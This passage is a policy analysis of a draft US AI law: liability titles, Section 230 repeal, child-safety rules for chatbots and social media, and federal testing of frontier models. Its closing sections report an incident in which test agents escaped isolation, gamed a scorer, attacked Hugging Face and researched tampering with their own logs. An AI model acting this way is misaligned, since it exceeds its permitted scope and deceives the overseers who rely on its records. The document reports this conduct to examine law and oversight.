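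The US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue in federal court for compensation, orders to change the product, and legal fees. Only the US Attorney General could seek civil penalties, and the draft doesn't specify an amount. The draft is unclear about whether companies could sue. The title's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer," and its definition of a claimant includes corporations, but the clause on who may sue does not list corporations.

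Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. For minors, the four years would not start until they turned 18, so Emma could sue until she was 22.

### Title III and a chatbot's own words

Title III would repeal Section 230 without replacing it. Its only other provisions would adjust statutes that refer to Section 230. The title would take effect two years after enactment.

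The repeal may change less for chatbots than its prominence suggests. Section 230 covers only content that others supply, and when a chatbot writes a meal plan for Emma, its developer cannot easily claim that someone else wrote it. American courts have not fully settled whether Section 230 ever covers what a model generates, but the statute's wording favors Emma's parents.

A Munich court ordered Google to stop falsely linking two Munich publishers to scams in its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, according to Glyn Moody in Techdirt's *Liability stories*. The court treated the overview as Google's own content. The system had drawn connections that appeared in none of the sources it linked to, so Google could not say that it was only passing on what others had written. The ruling does not bind American courts and did not interpret Section 230, but judges interpreting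 that law will face the same factual question of whether an AI summary contains claims that its sources do not.

Cases are harder when a chatbot quotes a harmful web page word for word, or when a company hosts characters that users have created for others to talk to. In both cases the company could argue that somebody else supplied the harmful part, but repeal would remove that argument.

Repeal would have a much larger effect on services that mostly carry other people's content. If Emma's parents sued the forum where members encouraged her to eat less, the forum would have a strong Section 230 defense today. After repeal it would lose that defense, but the parents would still need to show that the forum had violated a legal duty, and the First Amendment would still protect much of what its members wrote. Sites that host AI models uploaded by others would probably face new claims as well.

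Courts have been weakening Section 230 even without the bill. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the law is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, argues in its *Section 230 stories* that this removed the most valuable part of the law, its power to end weak cases early, before the costs mounted. On that view, Title III would complete the weakening of Section 230 that the courts have already begun.

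Social media companies still rely on what remains of Section 230. Meta asked a Los Angeles judge to throw out a verdict over harm to a young woman's mental health, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform itself, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. A company would have trouble making that argument if its own chatbot had written every message to the claimant.

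### What families and states can already do

Emma's parents could sue without waiting for Congress. Families have already been suing AI companies under ordinary state law, in suits much like those Title VII would allow. In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI, which lets one judge handle the questions they share, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported. The claimants allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous, reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. By 1 December there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

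One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that he had no history of mental illness and that over three months ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him he was bound to suffer. Their claims in this and two related suits include product liability, negligence and wrongful death. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), it is still an open question whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

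The early rulings mostly show that such cases can continue. In a suit over a boy's death, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the two founders of the chatbot company Character.AI and let claims against Google proceed because it allegedly helped the company, according to Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers worked on the case. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to throw out a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI had argued for dismissal on the grounds that the family already had a similar suit in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, so the ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

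For some claimants, state law may even be better than Title VII. In *Raine*, another of the California suits, the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a Minnesota law journal's site. A jury can apply that test without evidence of an alternative design, which Title VII's negligent-design ground requires in most cases. Title VII would override state law only where the two conflict, so lawyers would have to argue about whether the easier state test survived.

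Claimants would mainly gain uniformity and certainty. Every court would have to treat AI as a product, and companies could not use their terms of service to keep users out of court. Many current plaintiffs would not benefit, because Title VII has no clause applying it to earlier harm and courts do not normally apply new liability retroactively.

States have also been suing without a federal duty of care. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 for negligence, strict liability, deceptive practices and public nuisance, among other claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks the suit will probably give other plaintiffs a model to follow and show legislators which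 problems might need a statute, whether or not Florida wins (*Why Regulate Chatbots?*, 2026).

In October, eight more states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed similar suits against OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main allegation is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. This resembles Title VII's provision on broken promises, but the states are suing under existing laws.

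### California v. OpenAI

California's suit of 16 November 2026 concerns the conduct of AI agents rather than a chatbot conversation. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by the whole community. It seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the surrender of profits, and an order to change the company's practices.

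The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

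Blackburn's liability titles would fit this case poorly. Title I would not help Hugging Face, which was not using a chatbot when the agents attacked it. Title VII covers property damage and financial loss, but its strict liability ground and its alternative-design test both apply to a product "at the time of sale or distribution." The agents ran on experimental models in OpenAI's own tests. A lawyer could still argue negligence, but would be applying a product law to something OpenAI had not yet sold. California's older and vaguer laws cover the conduct more directly.

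### Speech, vagueness and the cost to small developers

Critics of the duty of care worry first about speech. A developer liable for any foreseeable harm, with no list of harms to go by, can protect itself by making its chatbot refuse whole subjects. That might keep dangerous diet advice from Emma but also deny another girl help with recovery. Masnick called the December version a "massively destructive internet policy overhaul," and *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act is every bit as bad*, a commentary on that outline, quoted him with approval.

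The draft has a partial remedy, but only in Title IV's separate duty of care for social media. That duty would not stop minors from deliberately searching for content or finding material on how to prevent harm, and the government could not enforce it on the basis of users' viewpoints. Title I has neither protection, although a chatbot's answers raise the same concern. Supporters would give up little by copying both clauses into Title I.

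Supporters can reply that these laws target design rather than ideas. A court can ask whether a company trained its chatbot to flatter users or keep them talking, without deciding which opinions it may express. The distinction works well for features such as late-night notifications, but less well when the dangerous feature is the advice itself, because fixing the design then means changing what the chatbot tells people. Neither side has a good general answer to that problem, and courts will probably have to decide it case by case.

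The complaint about vagueness is weaker. Doctors, drivers and shopkeepers have owed a duty of reasonable care for generations without a statute listing every possible accident. FTC rules would give developers more detail than most people under that duty get. But the rules might arrive late and would set only a minimum, so a developer that followed them could still face a claim that it should have done more.

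Litigants already dispute how far foreseeability extends. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company argues that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. Title I would not help the victims, because they were not the ones using ChatGPT. Title VII would let them sue, but the court would still have to decide whether the chatbot was a proximate cause of the shooting.

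Other critics focus on the draft's effect on innovation. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in *AI and kids safety need separate solutions not new problems* (2026) that the draft would hinder AI development and set back the debate on protecting children, and that some of its provisions have little to do with AI. Barnes & Thornburg saw a tension between the draft's language about innovation and the compliance and litigation it would bring.

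Blackburn answered such concerns in her April column by pointing to parents who had lost children and to recent verdicts against social media companies in California and New Mexico. In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (2026), Akhil Bhardwaj argued more broadly that companies should be liable for the real harm their chatbots cause. There is also an economic argument for liability. If the AI company does not pay for Emma's treatment, her family does, and the company has less reason to prevent the next case. But the verdicts Blackburn cited came under existing law, so they are evidence that juries will hold technology companies liable without a new law, as well as evidence that Congress should act.

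Small developers have a stronger complaint than large ones. The draft's general definitions include a "covered entity," for which the FTC would set thresholds such as $500 million in annual revenue or data on a million people. Neither Title I nor Title VII uses the term, so a student who releases a chatbot would owe the same duty as OpenAI. Reasonable care may depend on the circumstances, but strict liability applies regardless of a developer's size, and a single lawsuit could ruin a small company even if the company won.

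Developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter, might also be unable to use an exemption in Title VII. It spares a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification." But a change counts as one only if the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it, and an open license typically authorizes changes in advance. Suppose a university releases a model under such a license, and a stranger strips out its safety training and sells the result as a diet coach. The university could argue that its model was not defective when released. But unless Congress rewrote the definition to account for open models, the university might not be able to use the exemption, which seems intended for this situation.

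## Rules for children, social media and chatbots

Titles IV and V of the March draft would set rules for companies to follow before a child is harmed, while the liability titles mostly determine who pays afterward. Title IV, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), covers social media, online games, messaging apps and video streaming. Title V, the GUARD Act, covers chatbots. In the invented case of Emma, the 16-year-old with the homework app, Title V would govern the app, and Title IV the forum whose members told her to eat less.

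### Title IV: the Kids Online Safety Act

Title IV protects "minors," meaning people under 17, on services they use or are reasonably likely to use. The text from Senator Blackburn's office exempts nonprofits, schools, libraries, email, ordinary text messages, most news sites and business software. Title IV would not apply to Emma's forum if a charity ran it.

A covered platform would have to take reasonable care over its "design features" to prevent and mitigate seven groups of foreseeable harm:

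- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behavior
- depression and anxiety, if the symptoms are verifiable and diagnosable and relate to compulsive use
- patterns of use that indicate compulsive use
- physical violence, and harassment serious enough to affect a major part of a minor's life
- sexual exploitation and abuse
- the distribution, sale or use of narcotics, tobacco, cannabis, alcohol or gambling
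- financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices

A design feature is anything that encourages minors to visit more often, stay longer or do more on the platform. The draft's examples include endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications, badges and filters that alter a person's appearance. A late-night alert telling Emma that five members had commented on her weight would be a design feature. So would a recommendation system that used her data to fill her feed with posts telling her to eat less, although that feature is hard to separate from the content. The posts themselves are not a design feature, so the duty would not directly require the forum to delete them.

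The more specific safeguards apply when a platform "knows" that a user is a minor. That includes knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances," so a platform could not easily claim ignorance if a user regularly posted about being in tenth grade. It would have to let known minors limit who can contact them, hide their personal data, restrict the sharing of their location and cap their time on the service. By default, it would also have to limit features that prolong use and set each safeguard to the most protective level available, unless a parent chose otherwise.

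Parents could view a minor's privacy settings but change them only for a child under 13. They could also restrict purchases and see and limit the minor's total time on a platform. Emma's parents could see how many hours she spent on the forum, but Title IV would not require the forum to show them her messages or searches.

Anyone could report harm to a minor. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly US users would have 10 days to give a substantive response, and smaller ones 21 days. If a report concerned an imminent threat, the platform would have to respond as promptly as the threat required. Social media companies above the 10 million threshold would also have to publish a yearly report based on an independent audit.

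Two provisions deal with feeds. The first would let minors switch off personalized recommendations and see posts in chronological order. The second would give users of every age an easy way to switch away from a feed that ranks posts using data they did not supply for that purpose. Senator Blackburn's office describes the alternative feed in its summary as an algorithm that does not rely on user-specific data. Under the bill text, however, that feed could use the accounts a person follows, their search terms and their approximate location, but not their browsing history or guesses about their interests.

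The FTC would enforce all these rules. State attorneys general could sue over the safeguards, the required notices and the audit reports, but not over the duty of care. The draft also bars them from basing liability on a breach of that duty in a suit under state law. Title I has no such restriction, so the draft would let state officials enforce a duty of care against chatbot developers but not against social media companies.

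### KOSA's record in Congress

That restriction dates back to the debate over KOSA, which Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2022. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a version in July 2023, but several lawmakers wanted changes before a floor vote because LGBTQ+ groups feared it would damage their online communities, Axios (2023) reported. One fear was that a hostile attorney general could claim that material about gay or transgender life causes depression. In early 2024 the sponsors removed the states' power to enforce the duty of care, and the Senate passed the bill by a wide margin that July. House Republican leaders delayed it in December, and an aide told Axios (2024) that the party was concerned about free speech.

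On 29 June 2026 the House passed its own version, by 267 to 117, as part of a larger package called the KIDS Act. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), the package would require "reasonable policies" against certain harms but has no duty of care. Its negotiators had agreed to let states pass stricter laws, including ones with a duty of care. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee, called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling." Title IV would also let states pass stricter laws, so the two chambers disagreed mainly about whether federal law should include a duty of care.

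Blackburn was also bargaining with the administration. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported in June that the White House would support KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification in return for preempting some state AI laws. The talks were difficult because child-safety groups disliked giving up state laws and White House factions disagreed over how many to override.

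The Senate Commerce Committee approved Blackburn's revised text of KOSA by voice vote on 5 August. She told colleagues that the Senate could not accept the House version, which she called "toothless," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). The bill had 75 cosponsors by then, according to the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, in its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. If they all voted to end debate, they would easily defeat a filibuster, but getting the bill through the House would be harder.

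The Record reported that KOSA was unlikely to pass before the midterm elections but could pass in the session after them. The Senate does not appear to have held a floor vote on it by early December 2026. Unless both chambers pass the same text before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the next one without Blackburn, who is leaving the Senate to become governor of Tennessee.

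### Title V: the GUARD Act

Blackburn's office summarizes Title V in one line as "requirements for companies providing AI chatbot and companion services to protect kids." This leaves out the title's ban on AI companions for minors and its age checks for everyone else.

Title V would require every chatbot user to have an account. When the title took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze each existing account until its holder proved their age. New users would have to prove their age when they signed up, and companies would have to recheck accounts periodically.

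A company could verify a user's age with a government ID or any other commercially reasonable method that reliably tells adults from minors. Asking the user to tick a box or type a birth date would not be enough. The company also could not assume that someone was an adult because they shared an IP address or device with one, so verifying a mother's age would not cover her son's account on the family computer.

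The company would then have to keep anyone under 18 away from its AI companions, even with a parent's permission. Title V defines a companion as a chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like responses and whose design encourages or facilitates simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. Minors could still use other chatbots, but only after an age check. A 13-year-old without an ID might have trouble getting back into an ordinary homework tool, depending on which methods the company offered.

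It is unclear whether Emma's app would count as a companion. Its maker sells it for homework help but gave the chatbot a cheerful personality, and Emma confided in it for five months. A court could find that the design facilitated emotional interaction. The same reasoning would cover most popular general chatbots, which can discuss a breakup as well as algebra. If courts read the definition narrowly, though, the ban would not cover the app that hurt her.

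Other rules would apply whatever the user's age. A chatbot would have to disclose that it is an AI system at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes after that. It could not claim to be human or a licensed professional, and it would have to remind users regularly that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

Title V would also create two crimes, each with a fine of up to $100,000 per offense. The first is offering a chatbot while knowing of, or recklessly disregarding, a risk that it will solicit minors for sexually explicit conduct. The second covers chatbots that encourage suicide, self-injury or imminent violence. The March text does not limit the second crime to cases involving minors, although descriptions of the separate GUARD Act, including *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office,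 2026), mention only minors.

Breaking the rules on accounts, age checks, disclosures or companions would carry a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation. The draft does not specify whether each unverified account is a violation. If it is, a company that failed to check a million users could in theory owe $100 billion. The US Attorney General, not the FTC, would seek these penalties. State attorneys general could only ask a court to stop the conduct.

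The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the separate GUARD Act 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026, eight days after Blackburn announced her supporters. It did so despite what the bill's lead sponsor, Josh Hawley, described to Fox News as a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" (*Hawley champions GUARD Act*). Members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House, according to K-12 Dive. Like KOSA, the GUARD Act does not seem to have received a floor vote by early December.

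On 5 August the Commerce Committee approved a different bill, the CHATBOT Act, which Cruz sponsored with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and others. It would require a parent's consent before a teenager could open a chatbot account, and require companies to alert parents on linked family accounts when a child seemed suicidal. Hawley's bill would not let parents allow a 16-year-old to use a companion chatbot.

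### Where the two titles conflict

Blackburn combined two bills with different histories and did not fully reconcile them. For example, their age limits differ. Emma would lose Title IV's protections on the forum when she turned 17, but Title V would keep her from AI companions until she turned 18.

The bigger conflict is over age checks. Title IV states that it does not require platforms to verify ages or collect age data they do not already gather, but Title V requires both for chatbots. Many social media companies now build chatbots into their apps, so Title IV's disclaimer would make little difference to them. To keep offering the chatbots, they would have to check every chatbot user's age. Title V requires companies only to classify those users as under 18 or adult, so a company that recorded nothing more would not know which teenagers were under 17 and entitled to Title IV's safeguards.

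Title IV would have the Commerce Department study the best ways to verify age on a phone or computer, including the privacy risks, and report within a year. The timing is also odd, because by then chatbot companies would have been verifying ages for about six months.

Title V would let a company hire an outside firm to check ages, but would forbid the company to share age data with "any other entity." A company could probably comply by having users deal directly with the outside firm, which would send back only a yes or no. That would be good for privacy, but Congress could make the bill much clearer on this point.

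### Evidence on teenagers and AI companions

Surveys show that many teenagers use these systems, though their estimates differ. In April and May 2025, the research organization NORC surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that opposes AI companions for anyone under 18. Of those surveyed, 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. That autumn, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers and found that 64% used AI chatbots of any kind.

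Companions are a type of chatbot, so the first figure ought to be smaller than the second. The surveys used different wording, and many teenagers probably counted a general assistant like ChatGPT as a companion. Courts applying Title V's definition would have the same difficulty telling companions from general assistants. Neither survey can show whether companions harm the teenagers who use them, because each questioned people once and relied on what they reported about themselves.

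The evidence of harm comes mainly from individual families. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reported on Juliana, a Colorado girl who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. At a Senate hearing in 2025, parents of a 16-year-old alleged that ChatGPT had coached their son into suicide. Megan Garcia has made a similar allegation about Character.AI and her 14-year-old son, according to eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children*.

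Such cases can reveal serious failures in a product, especially when the family has the chat records. They cannot show how often those failures happen or how many teenagers a chatbot has helped, and it is difficult to know what would have happened without the chatbot. One of the best-known cases involves ChatGPT, a general assistant, and Title V's ban on companion chatbots might not have kept that boy from using it.

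Experiments could help separate cause from coincidence, but the best-known one excluded minors. In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks. The people who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. Congress would be banning companions for minors based on alarming cases and reasonable suspicion. That can be enough to justify a precaution, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

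### Privacy, anonymity and the courts

The strongest objections concern the law's effects on people it is not trying to protect. ITIF argued that Title V would impose age checks on users of every chatbot to keep minors away from one kind. Some adults would give up useful tools rather than hand over personal data. Others would worry that companies could link private conversations to their real names, with good reason if, for example, they were asking how to leave a violent husband.

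Title V would require companies to collect as little age data as possible, encrypt it when sending it and delete it when they no longer needed it. It would also ban them from selling the data. Companies could use a method that confirms a person's age without revealing a name, but the title would not require it, and an ID scan may be cheaper.

KOSA's critics doubt that its disclaimer on age checks would work in practice. According to Roll Call, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told readers that if the House bill made platforms liable for minors they "know" about, they would have to find out which users were teenagers. His argument also applies to Title IV, which, like the House bill, covers knowledge implied by the circumstances.

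In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld by 6 to 3 a Texas law that makes pornography sites check ages. Cruz cited the ruling when his committee considered a similar federal bill. But the Court reasoned that minors have no right to see such material and that the burden on adults was incidental. Most of what chatbots produce, by contrast, is lawful for a 15-year-old to read. In 2011 the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that a state could not simply create a new category of speech to keep from children.

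Social media laws fall in between. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a law requiring age checks on social media while a challenge continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026, as the House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced two child-safety bills, another federal court decision raised doubts about whether such laws could survive.

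It is also unclear whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the Garcia family's suit against Character.AI proceed and declined to hold at that early stage that it is. If higher courts agreed with her, Title V would be much easier to defend. If they did not, its weakest part would probably be the age check for all chatbots, since Congress could protect minors from companion chatbots without requiring proof of age for every homework tool and search assistant. The rule that a chatbot must not pretend to be human seems much easier to defend.

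### What parents' groups say in reply

KOSA's duty of care raises a separate free speech problem. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill "a dangerous assault on free speech" because it would let the government define lawful content as dangerous (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). ITIF expects platforms to hide helpful material on suicide, addiction or sexuality as a precaution.

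Parents' groups and their allies see the duty as a matter of product design. At a briefing by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the law professor Mary Graw Leary argued that social media companies want no duty to design safe products, even though they know of the harm from their own documents. In Fairplay's *Statement on Senate Commerce Committee Approving KOSA* (2026), Josh Golin, who runs the child advocacy group, called the Senate's KOSA "the most protective, popular, and bipartisan" of the children's bills. Bereaved parents brought pictures of their children to the August vote.

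That argument is less convincing for recommendations, because a platform could reduce its legal risk by showing teenagers less content of any kind about eating disorders. Title IV would let minors search for advice on recovery, but a girl who does not yet recognize her illness may never search for it.

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, warned after the August vote that KOSA could be "weaponized against LGBTQ+ young people" despite its ban on viewpoint-based enforcement. Senator Markey's office (2026) accused the FTC under Trump of already targeting transgender children. The 2024 revision had reassured some critics by not letting state attorneys general enforce the duty, but it left the FTC as the only enforcer, so the protection now depends heavily on who runs that agency.

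ITIF opposes banning AI companions for minors because some teenagers use them to practice social skills or seek emotional support. It also warns that a ban would lead American companies to stop developing safer versions for children. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), ITIF's Ambrose instead recommends parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. Families who support the GUARD Act cite children who died while relying on these products. A safer companion for teenagers may well be possible, but Title V has no exception that would let a company offer one.

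## Federal testing of the most powerful AI models

Title VI would require companies that build the most powerful AI systems to join a Department of Energy testing program before releasing them. It would cover far fewer products than the rules on children's chatbots, but it addresses larger dangers, such as loss of human control over AI.

Title VI comes from a Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley introduced with Richard Blumenthal on 29 September 2025. The March draft repeats the bill's operative text nearly word for word but leaves out its statement of purpose, which was to give Congress test results on which to base later rules. That purpose explains why developers would face heavy fines for staying out of the program even though no model could fail its tests.

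### The threshold of 10^26 operations

Title VI applies to any AI system that took more than 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) arithmetic operations to train. Engineers commonly estimate this number for a language model by multiplying its number of parameters (its adjustable values) by the number of words or word fragments in its training data, then by six. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion fragments would need about 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion fragments, it would need 1.2 × 10^26, and Title VI would apply.

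Developers can work out this number before they start training, but they learn what a model can do only after training. LawAI, a legal research group, argued in comments on a California report that a compute threshold, though imperfect, gives regulators the clearest and most verifiable test. It also warned that a law that isn't updated can soon stop covering the systems legislators had in mind. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the high thresholds in US bills follow an executive order by President Biden. The European Union has a lower threshold and can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, a power that Title VI does not include.

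The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution and the president signed it or Congress overrode a veto. Agency rules normally take effect unless Congress or a court stops them. Title VI instead requires Congress to approve the change first and provides no fast-track procedure, so 41 senators could block an update. One argument for this arrangement is that it stops a single official from extending fines of a million dollars a day to thousands of small companies, but it also makes it very hard to change a number that quickly becomes outdated.

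The number may already be out of date. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That count includes the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post pointed out that because Kaplan said only "most", Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

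Title VI might therefore cover Anthropic's strongest models but miss those just behind them. It could also burden the wrong developers, because a lab that wasted computing power would have to submit a mediocre model for testing, while a more efficient lab could release a better one without submitting it.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms rather than more computing. Since June, the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. Anthropic's framework (2026) would apply it only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic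 more than most of its competitors because he believes its training is unusually efficient.

A threshold of 10^25 operations would also become outdated. The program is planned to last seven years. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, by the end of that period a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using fewer than 10^24. Developers also often train a small model on the output of a larger one, and Title VI does not specify whether the larger model's training counts toward the smaller one's total.

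### What developers would have to do

A developer would have to participate in the program and give the Energy Department the information needed to run it. The department could request the system's code, training data, weights and design. Weights are the numerical values a model learns in training, and anyone who obtains them can run a copy of the model.

Anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced system for commercial use would count as a developer, even if they had only taken steps to start training it. The department could therefore ask for information long before the system is released.

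Nobody could deploy an advanced system without joining the program and giving the department everything it requested. A company that did both could legally release its model the day after alarming test results, because the text contains no safety criteria that a model must meet. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), a report on Hawley's bill, described the rule as a ban on release until a model met the bill's "required safety criteria." Senator Blackburn's office describes it more accurately, as a ban that lasts until the developer has complied with the program's requirements.

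Title VI is less clear about when a developer has complied. "Participate" could mean signing up, in which case a company could release a model while testing was still under way. It could also mean waiting for the department to finish its tests. Title VI sets no deadline for finishing them, so a backlog could keep a harmless model off the market for months.

The penalty for breaking either rule is a fine of at least $1 million per day. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's November account of its securities filing, or about $185 million a day. A full year of minimum fines would equal about two days of that revenue, so a company in a close race with its rivals might decide that an early release was worth the fines.

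Title VI sets no maximum fine, so a court could impose much more. But it names no official to seek the fine, and it has no clause like the one in Title V that lets the Attorney General ask a court to halt a violation.

The minimum fine would hurt small developers most. Suppose a university downloads an open model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, modifies it substantially for medical research and posts it online for doctors. The university would probably count as a developer. If it had not joined the program, it would owe at least $30 million after a month, and a judge could not reduce that sum on the grounds that the university was small or had made an honest mistake. Congress could fix this by tying the fine to revenue, which would also make it large enough to matter to Anthropic.

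### Classified tests and a plan for Congress

The Energy Department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the program. It would offer standardized, classified tests, including attacks by experts as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies. These experts would try to "jailbreak" each system, or trick it into ignoring its safety rules. Where feasible, the department would also arrange classified assessments by independent outsiders. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks, and the department would recommend ways to contain them.

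Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, and update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically. A licensing requirement could allow the government to refuse a release, a power Title VI itself does not grant. There would be little time to gather evidence for such a large step. The duty to participate would probably begin 180 days after enactment, under the draft's general rule on effective dates, which leaves about six months of compulsory testing before the plan is due.

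The program would also develop options for preventing or managing "artificial superintelligence" if it seemed likely to arise, including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures." The draft defines superintelligence as AI that can do three things:

- work independently and effectively for long periods toward broad goals
- match or exceed people at most mental tasks
- potentially change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control

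Under Title VI, the department could only study taking over a company and propose the idea to Congress, which would have to pass another law to allow it. Still, it is striking that a Republican senator included the idea in a bill named after Trump, whose administration has mostly asked AI companies to regulate themselves.

The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### Testing the definitions on the Hugging Face break-in

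The program would mainly estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident." The term covers weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure such as the power grid, and significant damage to civil liberties, competition and labor markets. It also covers two kinds of misbehavior by the AI itself, which the draft defines separately.

A "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of the following:

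- acts against its instructions or programming
- breaks rules that its designers or operators have set
- changes its operating rules or safety limits without permission
- goes beyond the scope they intended
- pursues goals they did not intend
- undermines oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- behaves unpredictably in some other way that is "harmful to humanity"

The draft defines "scheming behavior" as behavior meant to deceive an AI system's human designers or operators, such as hiding its true capabilities and objectives or trying to undermine oversight or shutdown.

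The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the subject of California's suit against OpenAI, is a good test of these definitions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI for the evaluator METR and described the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark on agents it meant to keep isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. More than half of the group went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Some also researched how to tamper with the records of their own actions.

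The inquiry was limited because OpenAI set the dates it covered and the investigators relied heavily on "often-unreliable" AI agents to read a huge volume of records. But the main facts easily meet the definition of a loss-of-control scenario, because the agents under investigation went beyond the scope of their tasks and broke the isolation OpenAI intended. The tampering probably also counts as scheming, because OpenAI's staff relied on the scores and records to oversee the agents, though a lawyer might object that the agents were trying to deceive a scoring program rather than a person.

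The first definition is arguably too broad to be useful. It covers acting against instructions even when no harm results, so it would include a chatbot that writes four paragraphs when its operator limits it to three. This would not create liability, because the definitions only determine what the program studies. But the resulting statistics could be hard to interpret, since one figure might combine trivial mistakes with attacks on other companies.

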